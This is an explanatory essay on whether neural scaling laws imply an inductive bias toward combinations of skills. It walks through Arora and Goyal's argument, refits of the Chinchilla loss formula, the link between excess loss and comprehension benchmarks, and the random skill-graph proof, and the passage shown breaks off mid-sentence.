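# Do scaling laws imply an inductive bias toward complex skills?

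## Scaling laws, excess loss and inductive bias

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The average prediction error falls over billions or trillions of tokens, and it falls further with more parameters and more text. This further decline is so regular that researchers fit a formula to it, called a scaling law, and use it to plan larger models.

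This procedure includes no rules for interpreting pronouns, yet language models have learned to interpret them. One test is a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made up in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but a reader picks the councilmen, knowing that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen want to avoid violence. Language models of around 2016 split about evenly between the two answers. Later ones get it right, and can also follow a page of argument.

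In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argued that scaling laws imply "a strong form of inductive bias", because a model that follows them becomes competent at combinations of skills that never appeared in its training data.

### Total loss and excess loss

The prediction error in a scaling law is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.08 if the model gave it one eighth. The average loss is zero only if the model gives every correct token a probability of one.

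No model can reach zero loss on real text, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. Suppose that after "she takes her coffee with", half of all writers would put "milk" and half "sugar". A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of one half and still has an average loss of 0.69. A worse model gives each word a probability of one quarter and the rest to words that nobody would write. Its loss is 1.39, half of which comes from the variation among writers and half from the model's error.

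The same split works for any text. Write $p(w)$ for the frequency with which people continue a passage with token $w$, and $q(w)$ for the model's probability. Then

$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)} \;=\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The left side is the expected cross-entropy loss. The first sum on the right is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The last sum is the excess loss, the part that a better model could remove. Arora and Goyal call it excess entropy. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match people's.

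Winograd's sentence shows why the split between irreducible and excess loss matters to them. A human reader is certain of the answer to "Who feared violence?", so the irreducible loss on that answer is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of 0.69 on it, all of it excess. On this view, mistakes of understanding add to the excess loss, which may be a small part of the total.

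How small, and how fast it shrinks, comes from a formula that a DeepMind team published in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss of each to its number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla on the strength of what they had found, and the formula took its name. As Arora and Goyal print it:

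$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The constant 1.61 is the lowest loss the formula allows, and is interpreted as the irreducible loss. The middle term is the loss from having only $N$ parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. The last term is the loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The excess loss is the sum of the middle and last terms.

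For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the size term is about 0.18 and the data term about 0.31, so the excess loss is about 0.49 and the total loss about 2.10. Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on ten times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). At that scale, the size term is 2.2 times smaller and the data term 1.9 times smaller, so the excess loss drops to about 0.25 and the total loss to about 1.86.

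So the total loss falls by 12 percent while the excess halves. Arora and Goyal argue that such a small drop in the total can bring visible new abilities because most of the total is loss that no model can remove. The improvement takes a hundred times the compute, since training requires roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations and both the parameters $N$ and the tokens $D$ grow tenfold. Here the number of operations rises from about $6\times10^{21}$ to about $6\times10^{23}$.

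### How firm the constants are

These constants come from one family of models trained on one body of text. Even the floor depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text more finely spreads the same unpredictability over more tokens, so each token has less of it. Arora and Goyal also give the floor as 1.61, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues published 1.69. The difference changes every total loss by 0.08 but doesn't affect the excess loss.

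In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) from the research organization Epoch AI made a more serious correction. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. The floor rose to 1.8172, the size term became 482.01 divided by $N^{0.3478}$, and the data term, which changed most, became 2085.43 divided by $D^{0.3658}$.

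The original fit had gone wrong in two places. Its optimizer had stopped too early, because the DeepMind team had averaged the fitting error over data points instead of summing it, as the team later confirmed. And the published exponents were rounded. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 looks harmless, but at a hundred billion tokens it inflates the data term by about 13 percent. The worked example comes out like this under each set of constants:

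| Constants | Floor | Total loss, 7B model → 70B model | Excess loss, 7B model → 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Arora and Goyal print them | 1.61 | 2.10 → 1.86 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 2.15 → 1.92 | 0.46 → 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.17 → 1.97 | 0.36 → 0.16 |

All three give fairly similar totals but differ much more on the excess. Still, the excess falls by half or a little more under each of them, and the argument uses that part of the example.

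Other checks have been more favorable to the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper's parameter counts are ambiguous, by as much as 15.2 percent for some models. They refitted the formula using three ways of counting parameters and found no meaningful change in any of the five constants. The best ratio of data to size also stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the worked example.

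The floor is hard to determine by fitting a curve. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that nobody can compute excess loss from the text alone, since that would require knowing how unpredictable people find the text. In practice, the floor is the constant that remains after subtracting the two shrinking terms from the fitted curve, so it changes with the formula chosen for those terms.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, ran into this at Meta. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power $k$, so that model size and data interact:

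$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the Chinchilla form. On their own set of 134 training runs, they found $k$ near 0.31, and the fitted floor $E$ fell from 1.75 to 1.14. On another group's runs, $E$ fell from 0.45 to 0.03. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides into floor and excess, and they don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable.

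For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside their range, both of their fits give a total loss of about 2.6. The excess loss is about 0.9 under the Chinchilla form and about 1.5 under their own. When the model and its data are both ten times larger, the excess falls by a little over half under the Chinchilla form, but by only about 40 percent under theirs. Their form predicted their largest runs better, with an average error of 0.7 percent against 5.2 percent. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, the fitted interaction was weak and the two forms did about equally well.

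Keeping the Chinchilla form doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the reconstruction by Besiroglu and colleagues, and then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. Far beyond the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit, but on synthetic data, the estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

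Arora and Goyal rely only on the general form of the scaling law, in which excess loss falls as an inverse power of model size and of data, and nothing here casts doubt on that form. But the claim that making a model ten times larger halves its excess loss is only a fair rule of thumb for one family of models, so any claim about how quickly skills arrive is also approximate.

### Inductive bias

Suppose that a learner has seen the councilmen sentence together with this one: "The teachers kept the pupils indoors because they expected a storm." In the first, "they" are the councilmen, and in the second the teachers. Two rules fit both examples:

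- "They" refers to the subject of the main clause.
- "They" refers to whichever group's state of mind or conduct would explain the action.

If one word is changed, so that the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *advocated* violence, the two rules give different answers. "They" still refers to the councilmen under the subject rule, but under the explanation rule it refers to the demonstrators, which is how any reader would understand it. The two training sentences don't distinguish between the rules, so if the learner settles on one, something other than those sentences determined which.

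A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of the rules that fit its training data over others that fit equally well. It may come from the network's architecture, the way training adjusts the parameters, or the point where training starts. Practitioners often use the term more loosely. Yi Tay, in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, applies it to "the one or few things that you did to the model" that made it do better, and he would include prompting methods. The narrower sense is the one that matters for combinations of skills, because the difficulty there is that the training data don't determine which rule to apply to new cases.

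A learner needs such a bias to beat guessing. Suppose there are three new cases, each with the answer yes or no, so the answers can turn out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, any guess on any case is right in four of them, however the learner used its training data. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show this in general. Averaged over every way the unseen cases could turn out, every learner does only as well as guessing. A learner that beats guessing in practice therefore has a bias that suits the actual world.

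A model that predicts fresh text better than chance therefore has *some* inductive bias, and showing this doesn't require a scaling law. It is harder to show that a model has the kind of bias Arora and Goyal claim, which lets it generalize to new combinations of skills, and to determine whether a falling loss curve can reveal that bias.

### Three readings of the question

"Scaling laws imply an inductive bias" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

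Scaling laws could imply an inductive bias toward complex skills in the sense of being evidence that the learner already has one. Researchers observe that loss falls as a power law and infer that the learner must have the bias, since a learner without it would not have produced the curve. This inference fails if learners without the bias produce the same curve, and the obvious candidates are learners whose power laws arise from memorization alone.

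The claim can also be about measurement. Arora and Goyal write in their abstract that the scaling laws *imply* a bias, but in their conclusion they write that the scaling law "quantifies a powerful inductive bias in pre-trained models". This is a more demanding claim, because a number that measures the bias has to change when the bias changes and otherwise stay the same. Tay reports that changing the training objective, which he counts as changing the inductive bias, drastically altered how a family of Google models improved with scale on a set of hard tasks. But training the same learner on different text can also change a scaling curve, so the exponents describe the learner and the text together.

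The claim can also be that growing the model creates the bias or strengthens it. A small model and a large one of the same design would then be biased toward different rules, rather than share a fixed bias that shows up in the curve. This reading starts from *Why Larger Models Learn More*, where Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a power law already suggests that a larger model learns parts of the data which a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training text.

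The Chinchilla formula shows what they mean. With unlimited data, the data term vanishes and the size term stays. Our 7-billion-parameter model would then reach a loss of about 1.79 and overtake the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.86, so it was only undertrained. But a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters would never reach 1.86 on any amount of text. (Huang and colleagues give Chinchilla's exponents as 0.46 and 0.51 instead of the loss formula's 0.34 and 0.28, but the conclusion holds with the correct ones.) The formula doesn't show whether the larger model prefers different rules or just has room for more of them.

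### The premises of the argument

Arora and Goyal's own case runs as follows. Some of the steps are assumptions about language, some are definitions, and one is a theorem.

1. Prediction loss follows a scaling law. As parameters and data grow, it falls as an inverse power of each, toward a floor.
2. The floor is the unpredictability of the text itself. A model with unlimited parameters and data would learn the distribution of language perfectly, so all loss above the floor is the model's error.
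3. Understanding text draws on a set of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Nobody has to know the list. It can be very long, provided that there are far fewer skills than pieces of text.
4. Each piece of text, somewhere between a paragraph and a few pages, requires exactly $k$ of these skills. A diagram that links every text to its $k$ skills is the skill graph.
5. Multiple-choice comprehension questions, added to the texts at test time, can test whether the model understands them. Its average loss on the questions stays close to its excess loss on ordinary prediction, within a small factor such as 1.1.
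6. Skills mix at random. For each text, nature draws the $k$ skills independently from one underlying distribution, and an unknown process then writes a text that needs them.
7. Competence at a skill is the share of texts requiring it whose questions the model answers correctly. A wrong answer counts against every skill that the text requires, and the texts with wrong answers may lie anywhere in the skill graph.
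8. From these assumptions a theorem about random graphs follows: as excess loss falls, competence at skill combinations, sets of $k'$ skills needed together, improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.
9. There are far more combinations than training examples. Ten thousand skills allow about $10^{16}$ sequences of four, while a corpus of ten trillion tokens has $10^{13}$ tokens in all. A model that is competent at even a tenth of the combinations must therefore be competent at many that it never saw.
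10. The training examples did not settle those unseen cases, so an inductive bias of the learner did.

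## Whether lower prediction loss means better comprehension

Premise 5 links predicting text to understanding it. If it is false, a falling loss curve shows only that models are getting better at predicting tokens. Arora and Goyal stated the premise precisely, but the intuition behind it and some of the doubts about it are older.

### The informal argument

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a model has to learn to reach each level of loss. Branwen wrote it after OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. He measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options (0.69 in natural logarithms). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces the loss to about 5 bits,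 learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together reduces it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and from there each further gain is small and hard to achieve.

Branwen's example of a small gain is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Any reader would notice if it had "he" instead. A model that guesses between the two pronouns adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Branwen estimates that describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

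By his figures, people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and the models of 2020 were still more than 0.4 bits worse. He argues that a model at that stage has already learned the easy regularities but still makes mistakes about causes, motives and long chains of reasoning, so it can only improve by getting better at those.

A model with no excess loss would continue any text with the same probabilities as people do, including a text in which someone answers hard questions about a story. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that each earlier reduction in loss comes from better understanding. A model can also lower its loss by memorizing more names, song lyrics and software licences. Branwen gives this as one of his own reasons for doubt, writing that a model might absorb more and more facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". He thought GPT-3 had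 shown otherwise.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that most of the abilities people care about could depend on the last bit of excess loss, a difference so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to detect it. In that case, a perfect predictor would still understand everything, but no model that anyone could afford to train would come close. The informal argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much comprehension improves for a given drop in loss.

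### From one pronoun to an assumption

Arora and Goyal start from Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, where a model that can't choose which group the pronoun refers to has an excess loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Because ambiguous pronouns are common in English, they conclude that a model which can't resolve them must have a large excess loss at many places in the surrounding text, and that scaling will tend to eliminate such errors because it reduces the excess loss.

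The argument is weakest where it moves from answering the question to predicting the surrounding text. Newspapers don't follow the sentence with "Who feared violence?", so a misreading raises the loss only where the continuation depends on who was afraid. It has no effect on the loss if the next sentence is about the weather. But if the next sentence is "The mayor was just as worried", a model that has connected the fear with the city's side will give "mayor" a higher probability than a model that hasn't.

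Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a thousand depends on an ambiguous pronoun, and that a model always guesses evenly between two options. These guesses add 0.69 divided by 1,000, or about 0.0007, to its average loss per token. In the Chinchilla example, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters cut the excess loss by 0.24. Resolving every pronoun correctly would account for only 0.3 percent of that drop, so the model could achieve nearly all of it and still guess at every pronoun. Even if one token in fifty depended on a pronoun, the share would be only about 6 percent.

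Arora and Goyal close this gap by assuming that the loss on comprehension questions stays close to the excess loss (premise 5, which they call the *Cloze Sufficiency Assumption*). With their factor of 1.1, a model with an excess loss of 0.48 would have a loss of between 0.44 and 0.53 on the questions. If the excess loss halves, so does the loss on the questions, give or take the same factor. The later steps depend on this proportionality.

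They make the assumption easier to satisfy by letting the process that writes the questions tailor them to the model being tested. Some freedom of this kind seems necessary, because the assumption equates a loss per question with a loss per token. If the excess loss is 0.24 per token, a 500-token text has a total excess loss of 120, and how much of that is reflected in the answers to a few questions depends on what the questions are about. But the more freedom the process has, the less clear it is that the questions still test comprehension.

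### What Theorem 3 proves

Arora and Goyal support the assumption with a theorem. If the model's excess loss at some position in a text is $\varepsilon$, there is a two-choice question that the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

The proof constructs the question by comparing people's word probabilities with the model's. It lists the words that people use more often than the model predicts, and the question is whether the next word is on that list (option a) or not (option b). In the earlier example, half the writers take their coffee with milk and half with sugar, while the model gives each of those words a probability of one quarter and the remaining half to words nobody would write. The list is therefore "milk" and "sugar". People's next word is always on the list, but the model gives the list a total probability of only one half, so the model is wrong half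 the time.

The model's error on this question is the largest difference between the probability that people give to any set of words and the probability that the model gives to the same set. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that difference to at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. In the coffee example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.69, so the limit is 0.59, and the actual error is 0.5. The theorem uses a limit of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which is twice as large. Here it comes to 1.18, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The theorem still holds with this looser limit, and both limits grow with the square root of $\varepsilon$.

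The theorem is much weaker than the assumption. Its question is whether a word is on a list of possible next words, so answering it is just another form of next-word prediction. Arora and Goyal call such questions "fairly artificial". It is also easy to show that the model answers some such question well, since a list of every word in the language would do. The proof establishes something stronger, because it uses the list on which people and the model differ most, and the model must come at least as close to people on every other list. But this result covers only lists of possible next words, and a question like "Who feared violence?" isn't about the next word.

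The rate is different too. In the table, each row has half the excess loss of the row above. (The theorem applies to one position at a time, but its bound also holds for averages, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.)

| Average excess loss per token | Loss per question, if the assumption holds | Highest error rate that Theorem 3 allows |
|---|---|---|
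| 0.48 | 0.44 to 0.53 | 98% |
| 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 69% |
| 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 49% |
| 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 35% |

Halving the excess loss halves the middle column but lowers the bound in the last column only by a factor of 1.41, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. As a rule of thumb, a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much data uses 100 times the compute and has half the excess loss. Halving the bound therefore takes 10,000 times the compute, while halving the loss on the questions under the assumption takes 100 times.

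The square root is the smaller problem, because it disappears when readers are certain of the answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $q$, its excess loss on that answer is $-\log q$ and its chance of being wrong is $1-q$, which is never larger than $-\log q$. A model with an excess loss of 0.05 on such answers is therefore wrong at most 5 percent of the time, while the theorem's bound is 32 percent. The larger problem is that Theorem 3 doesn't show that a low excess loss on ordinary text leads to a low excess loss on the answers. That link needs empirical evidence.

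### Loss and benchmark scores

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks. The losses are comparable because all the models used the same English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the team tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

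On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell, and models with the same loss had about the same score whatever their size. The correlation between loss and score was −0.988 on WinoGrande, one of the eight, which tests ambiguous pronouns. It was −0.972 on a Chinese pronoun benchmark, and −0.963 and −0.993 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. So for the kind of skill in Winograd's example, lower loss very consistently goes with better comprehension.

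Even so, a strong correlation is not enough, because the assumption requires a model's loss on the questions to fall in proportion to its excess loss. If the excess loss halved while the loss on the questions fell in a straight line from 0.69 to 0.60, the correlation would be perfect, but under the assumption the loss on the questions should have fallen to about 0.35.

On the other four benchmarks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to climb. These benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and mathematics; a similar Chinese set; and English and Chinese versions of a collection of mathematical word problems. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 percent. While a model gives the right option an average probability of 25 percent, its average loss on the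 questions can't be below $\log 4$, or 1.39. The excess loss was falling all that time, so the assumption fails on these questions until the pretraining loss reaches the threshold.

Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are simply harder. One of the reading-comprehension sets has nearly the same format as MMLU, but it gives the model the article that contains the answer. They also explain that pretraining loss and loss on a task can diverge because pretraining loss is an average over every token in every document, and some documents have much higher losses than others. If the training text contains nothing like the task, the loss on the task may also depend on other things, such as model size.

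Arora and Goyal could reply that they predict competence only on text from the training distribution, where law exam questions are rare. That is fair, but it narrows their claim, because many of the abilities that make language models interesting are also rare in ordinary text.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's LLaMA models. They read the models' losses and their scores on six tasks off published figures. For each task, nearly all the points for four model sizes lay on one curve. The exception was the largest model early in its training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of how Meta had smoothed its curves. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer.

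### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A score that stays flat and then climbs resembles this pattern. If comprehension develops this way, a smooth loss curve would do little to help predict it.

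In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has a five-token answer, and a growing model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. If only a completely correct answer counts, and the tokens are independent, the model's accuracy goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. Plotted against model size, this looks like a sudden jump. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives an average of 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5, a steady improvement. A small test set exaggerates the jump, since an accuracy of a fraction of a percent will usually show up as zero.

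"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases came from two metrics, one giving credit only for an exact match and the other only when the correct option had the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the second metric disappeared when the paper instead used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

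This supports Arora and Goyal, who prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually. In the five-token example, though, what falls smoothly is the model's loss on the answer's tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for illustration that it follows a power law. The example explains how steady progress on a task can look like a jump, but it doesn't show that this progress keeps pace with improvement in the average loss on all text.

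Du and colleagues then tried smooth metrics on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, and the threshold remained. The average probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. In their tests, the score was no better than 0.75 before the threshold.

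The dispute is still open. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the work on metrics had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smooth metrics remove some jumps but leave others. In one remaining case, the results of training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups that are far apart, which a change of metric doesn't easily explain.

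### How often scores follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, a larger sample than the 12 benchmarks Du and colleagues chose. They checked whether scores on each task followed a simple formula in the pretraining loss. Scores did so on 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

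Of these 28 tasks, the ones that conflict with the premise that lower loss brings comprehension are those where performance showed no trend or got worse. A sudden take-off is still an improvement, and a noisy trend may be one too. The formula can't predict the score in these cases, but that is a bigger problem for anyone planning a larger model than for the premise.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the result can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense continuations. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed clearly better for a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions and answers, switching from C4 to code reversed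 which training text seemed better.

Differences in set-up also affected the results. A second study included ten of the same tasks and found visibly different trends on three of them. On a common-sense quiz, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, though the two studies used different numbers of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make such results more regular, as they once did for training neural networks.

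Two of the authors have since suggested one such improvement. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. For models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. The law was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. This sensitivity also affects task scores, which have problems of their own, so poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity among small models.

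Lourie, Cho and colleagues also adopt a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). It holds that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. Their paper assumes this, and later sections discuss models that have the same loss but behave differently.

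The correspondence is compatible with the figure of 39 percent. It means that, for a given body of training text, each task has some curve linking score to loss. The curve may be flat for a long stretch and then steep, or may even turn down, and it may not be predictable in advance. Arora and Goyal require a specific curve, on which the loss on the questions falls in proportion to the excess loss.

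Some of the missing information may be in the losses on individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the idea that averaging these losses hides useful signals, and that no single simple formula can fit every task. It trains a neural network to forecast task scores from the individual token losses.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied which skills models learn as their loss falls. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks throughout training, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, then simple string operations, then picking facts out of a passage and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic and simple world knowledge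 followed, and multi-step arithmetic came late.

Models therefore do gain skills as loss falls, in a fairly fixed order, but we can't tell from the loss curve alone which skill a model has just gained. The scoring may explain part of the order, because Liu and colleagues counted only exact matches. As in the five-token example, a task with a long answer will reach 80 percent accuracy later than a task with a short one, even if the model is equally good at each token. The order was also stable only when they used the same accuracy threshold for every model, not when they measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

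### Averages over many tasks

A common reply to results like these is that average performance can be predictable even when performance on single tasks is not. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described language models' performance as "predictable at a general level", but said that a specific ability could still appear abruptly. Du and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues, whose 46 tasks gave the 39 percent figure, also fitted a power law linking perplexity to the error rate averaged over many tasks.

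An average score can rise smoothly even when performance on each task jumps suddenly. Suppose a model jumps from guessing to succeeding on each of 100 tasks at a different loss, and these losses are evenly spread. As the loss falls, the average score rises in a nearly straight line. The rise is smooth because the jumps are spread out. By contrast, scores on the four hard benchmarks in Du and colleagues' study all began to climb at a loss of about 2.2, so their average would begin to climb there too.

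The reply fits well with Arora and Goyal's assumption, which is also about an average, so a model can satisfy it while failing badly at some skills. But their average is over naturally occurring text, while a benchmark average weights tasks as its designers chose. A smooth curve for 46 tasks is therefore weak evidence about performance on questions about ordinary prose, where a few common skills may make up most of the total.

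These studies also don't test the factor of 1.1. They compare scores with total loss, but the assumption is about excess loss, which depends on where the floor is. The Meta team's two formulas give excess losses of about 0.9 and about 1.5 for the same model, a ratio of 1.7. With that much uncertainty in excess loss, no one can currently check for agreement to within 10 percent. The looser claim that comprehension improves on average as loss falls has good support, especially for pronouns and reading, but the exact proportionality that the theorem about skill combinations starts from is still an assumption.

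## The proof that lower loss brings combinations of skills

If premise 5 holds, a language model's loss on comprehension questions rises and falls with its excess loss. But the loss on these questions is an average over all texts, so it gives no information about any particular skill. To get from the average to single skills, and then to combinations, Arora and Goyal prove a theorem about a mathematical model of how texts connect to skills.

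### The skill graph

The skill graph links each text to the $k$ skills that nature drew for it at random (premises 4 and 6). The proof requires only that the draws are independent and that there are far more texts than skills. It doesn't depend on what the skills are or how nature turns them into a text with questions.

A model's competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both. If Winograd's sentence about the councilmen needs five skills, it counts toward competence at each skill, each of the ten pairs, and each of the ten triples. If the model answers "Who feared violence?" incorrectly, it therefore loses credit for all five skills and every combination of them, even if it interpreted everything in the sentence correctly except "because".

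The proof treats each text as right or wrong, so Arora and Goyal have to convert the loss into a share of wrong texts, which they call $\theta$. They count a text as wrong if the loss on its questions is at least 1/2. For a single question, that means the model gave the correct answer a probability of 61 percent or less. If the average loss is $\delta$, then $\theta$ is at most $2\delta$, since a larger share of wrong texts would by itself push the average above $\delta$. For example, an average loss of 0.05 gives a $\theta$ of at most 0.1.

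### Why averaging is not enough

Suppose each of 1,000 texts needs eight skills, and a model gets 100 of the texts wrong, so that $\theta = 0.1$. The graph has 8,000 links, and 800 of them go to texts the model gets wrong. If all skills are equally common, then on average 10 percent of a skill's links go to texts the model gets wrong, whichever texts those are.

The average doesn't show how the errors are spread over the skills. The model learned from texts that draw on the same skills, so its mistakes may cluster unpredictably. Arora and Goyal therefore let the errors fall on any set of texts, including the one an opponent who could see the whole graph would pick to do the most damage.

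Suppose the opponent wants to concentrate the errors in one fifth of the skills, which have 1,600 of the 8,000 links. If all 800 links from wrong texts led to those skills, they would have an error rate of 50 percent and the remaining skills would have no errors. Averaging can't rule out this case. It shows only that, with an average error of 10 percent, no more than a fifth of the skills can have an error above 50 percent.

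Arora and Goyal describe the difficulty a little differently. They mark as incorrect an equation that sets the skills' average failure rate equal to $k$ times the texts' average loss. The error is the factor $k$, and without it the equation holds for every set of wrong texts. The argument still needs a limit on the spread.

### Counting over random graphs

Random mixing makes it hard for the opponent to confine the damage to the chosen fifth of the skills. A text damages only that fifth if all eight of its skills lie there, which has a probability of $0.2^8$, or about 1 in 400,000. The opponent won't find 100 such texts among 1,000, and has to use texts that also damage other skills.

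The proof works by counting. Fix a set of 100 texts and a fifth of the skills before drawing any links. Of the 800 links from those texts, about 160 should land in that fifth. The probability of more landing there by chance shrinks very fast, and for 491 or more it is roughly $2^{-469}$. There are roughly $2^{469}$ ways to choose 100 texts out of 1,000, so the expected number of sets that an opponent could use to put at least 491 links into the chosen fifth is about one. For any higher share of the links, the expected number of such sets goes to zero as the number of texts grows, so almost every random graph has none. Since 491 is 31 percent of the fifth's 1,600 links, the error rate there can't go above about 31 percent.

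There are also many ways to choose the fifth of the skills, but texts outnumber skills so heavily that this factor makes no difference. This argument is an example of the probabilistic method, which means proving that something bad doesn't occur by showing that the expected number of occurrences is close to zero.

Theorem 8 is the general version. Here $\theta$ is the share of texts that the model gets wrong, $\alpha$ is the share of skills for which the theorem promises nothing, and $\beta$ is how many times the average error the other skills may have. It requires $\beta > 1$ and $\alpha\beta < 1$. If

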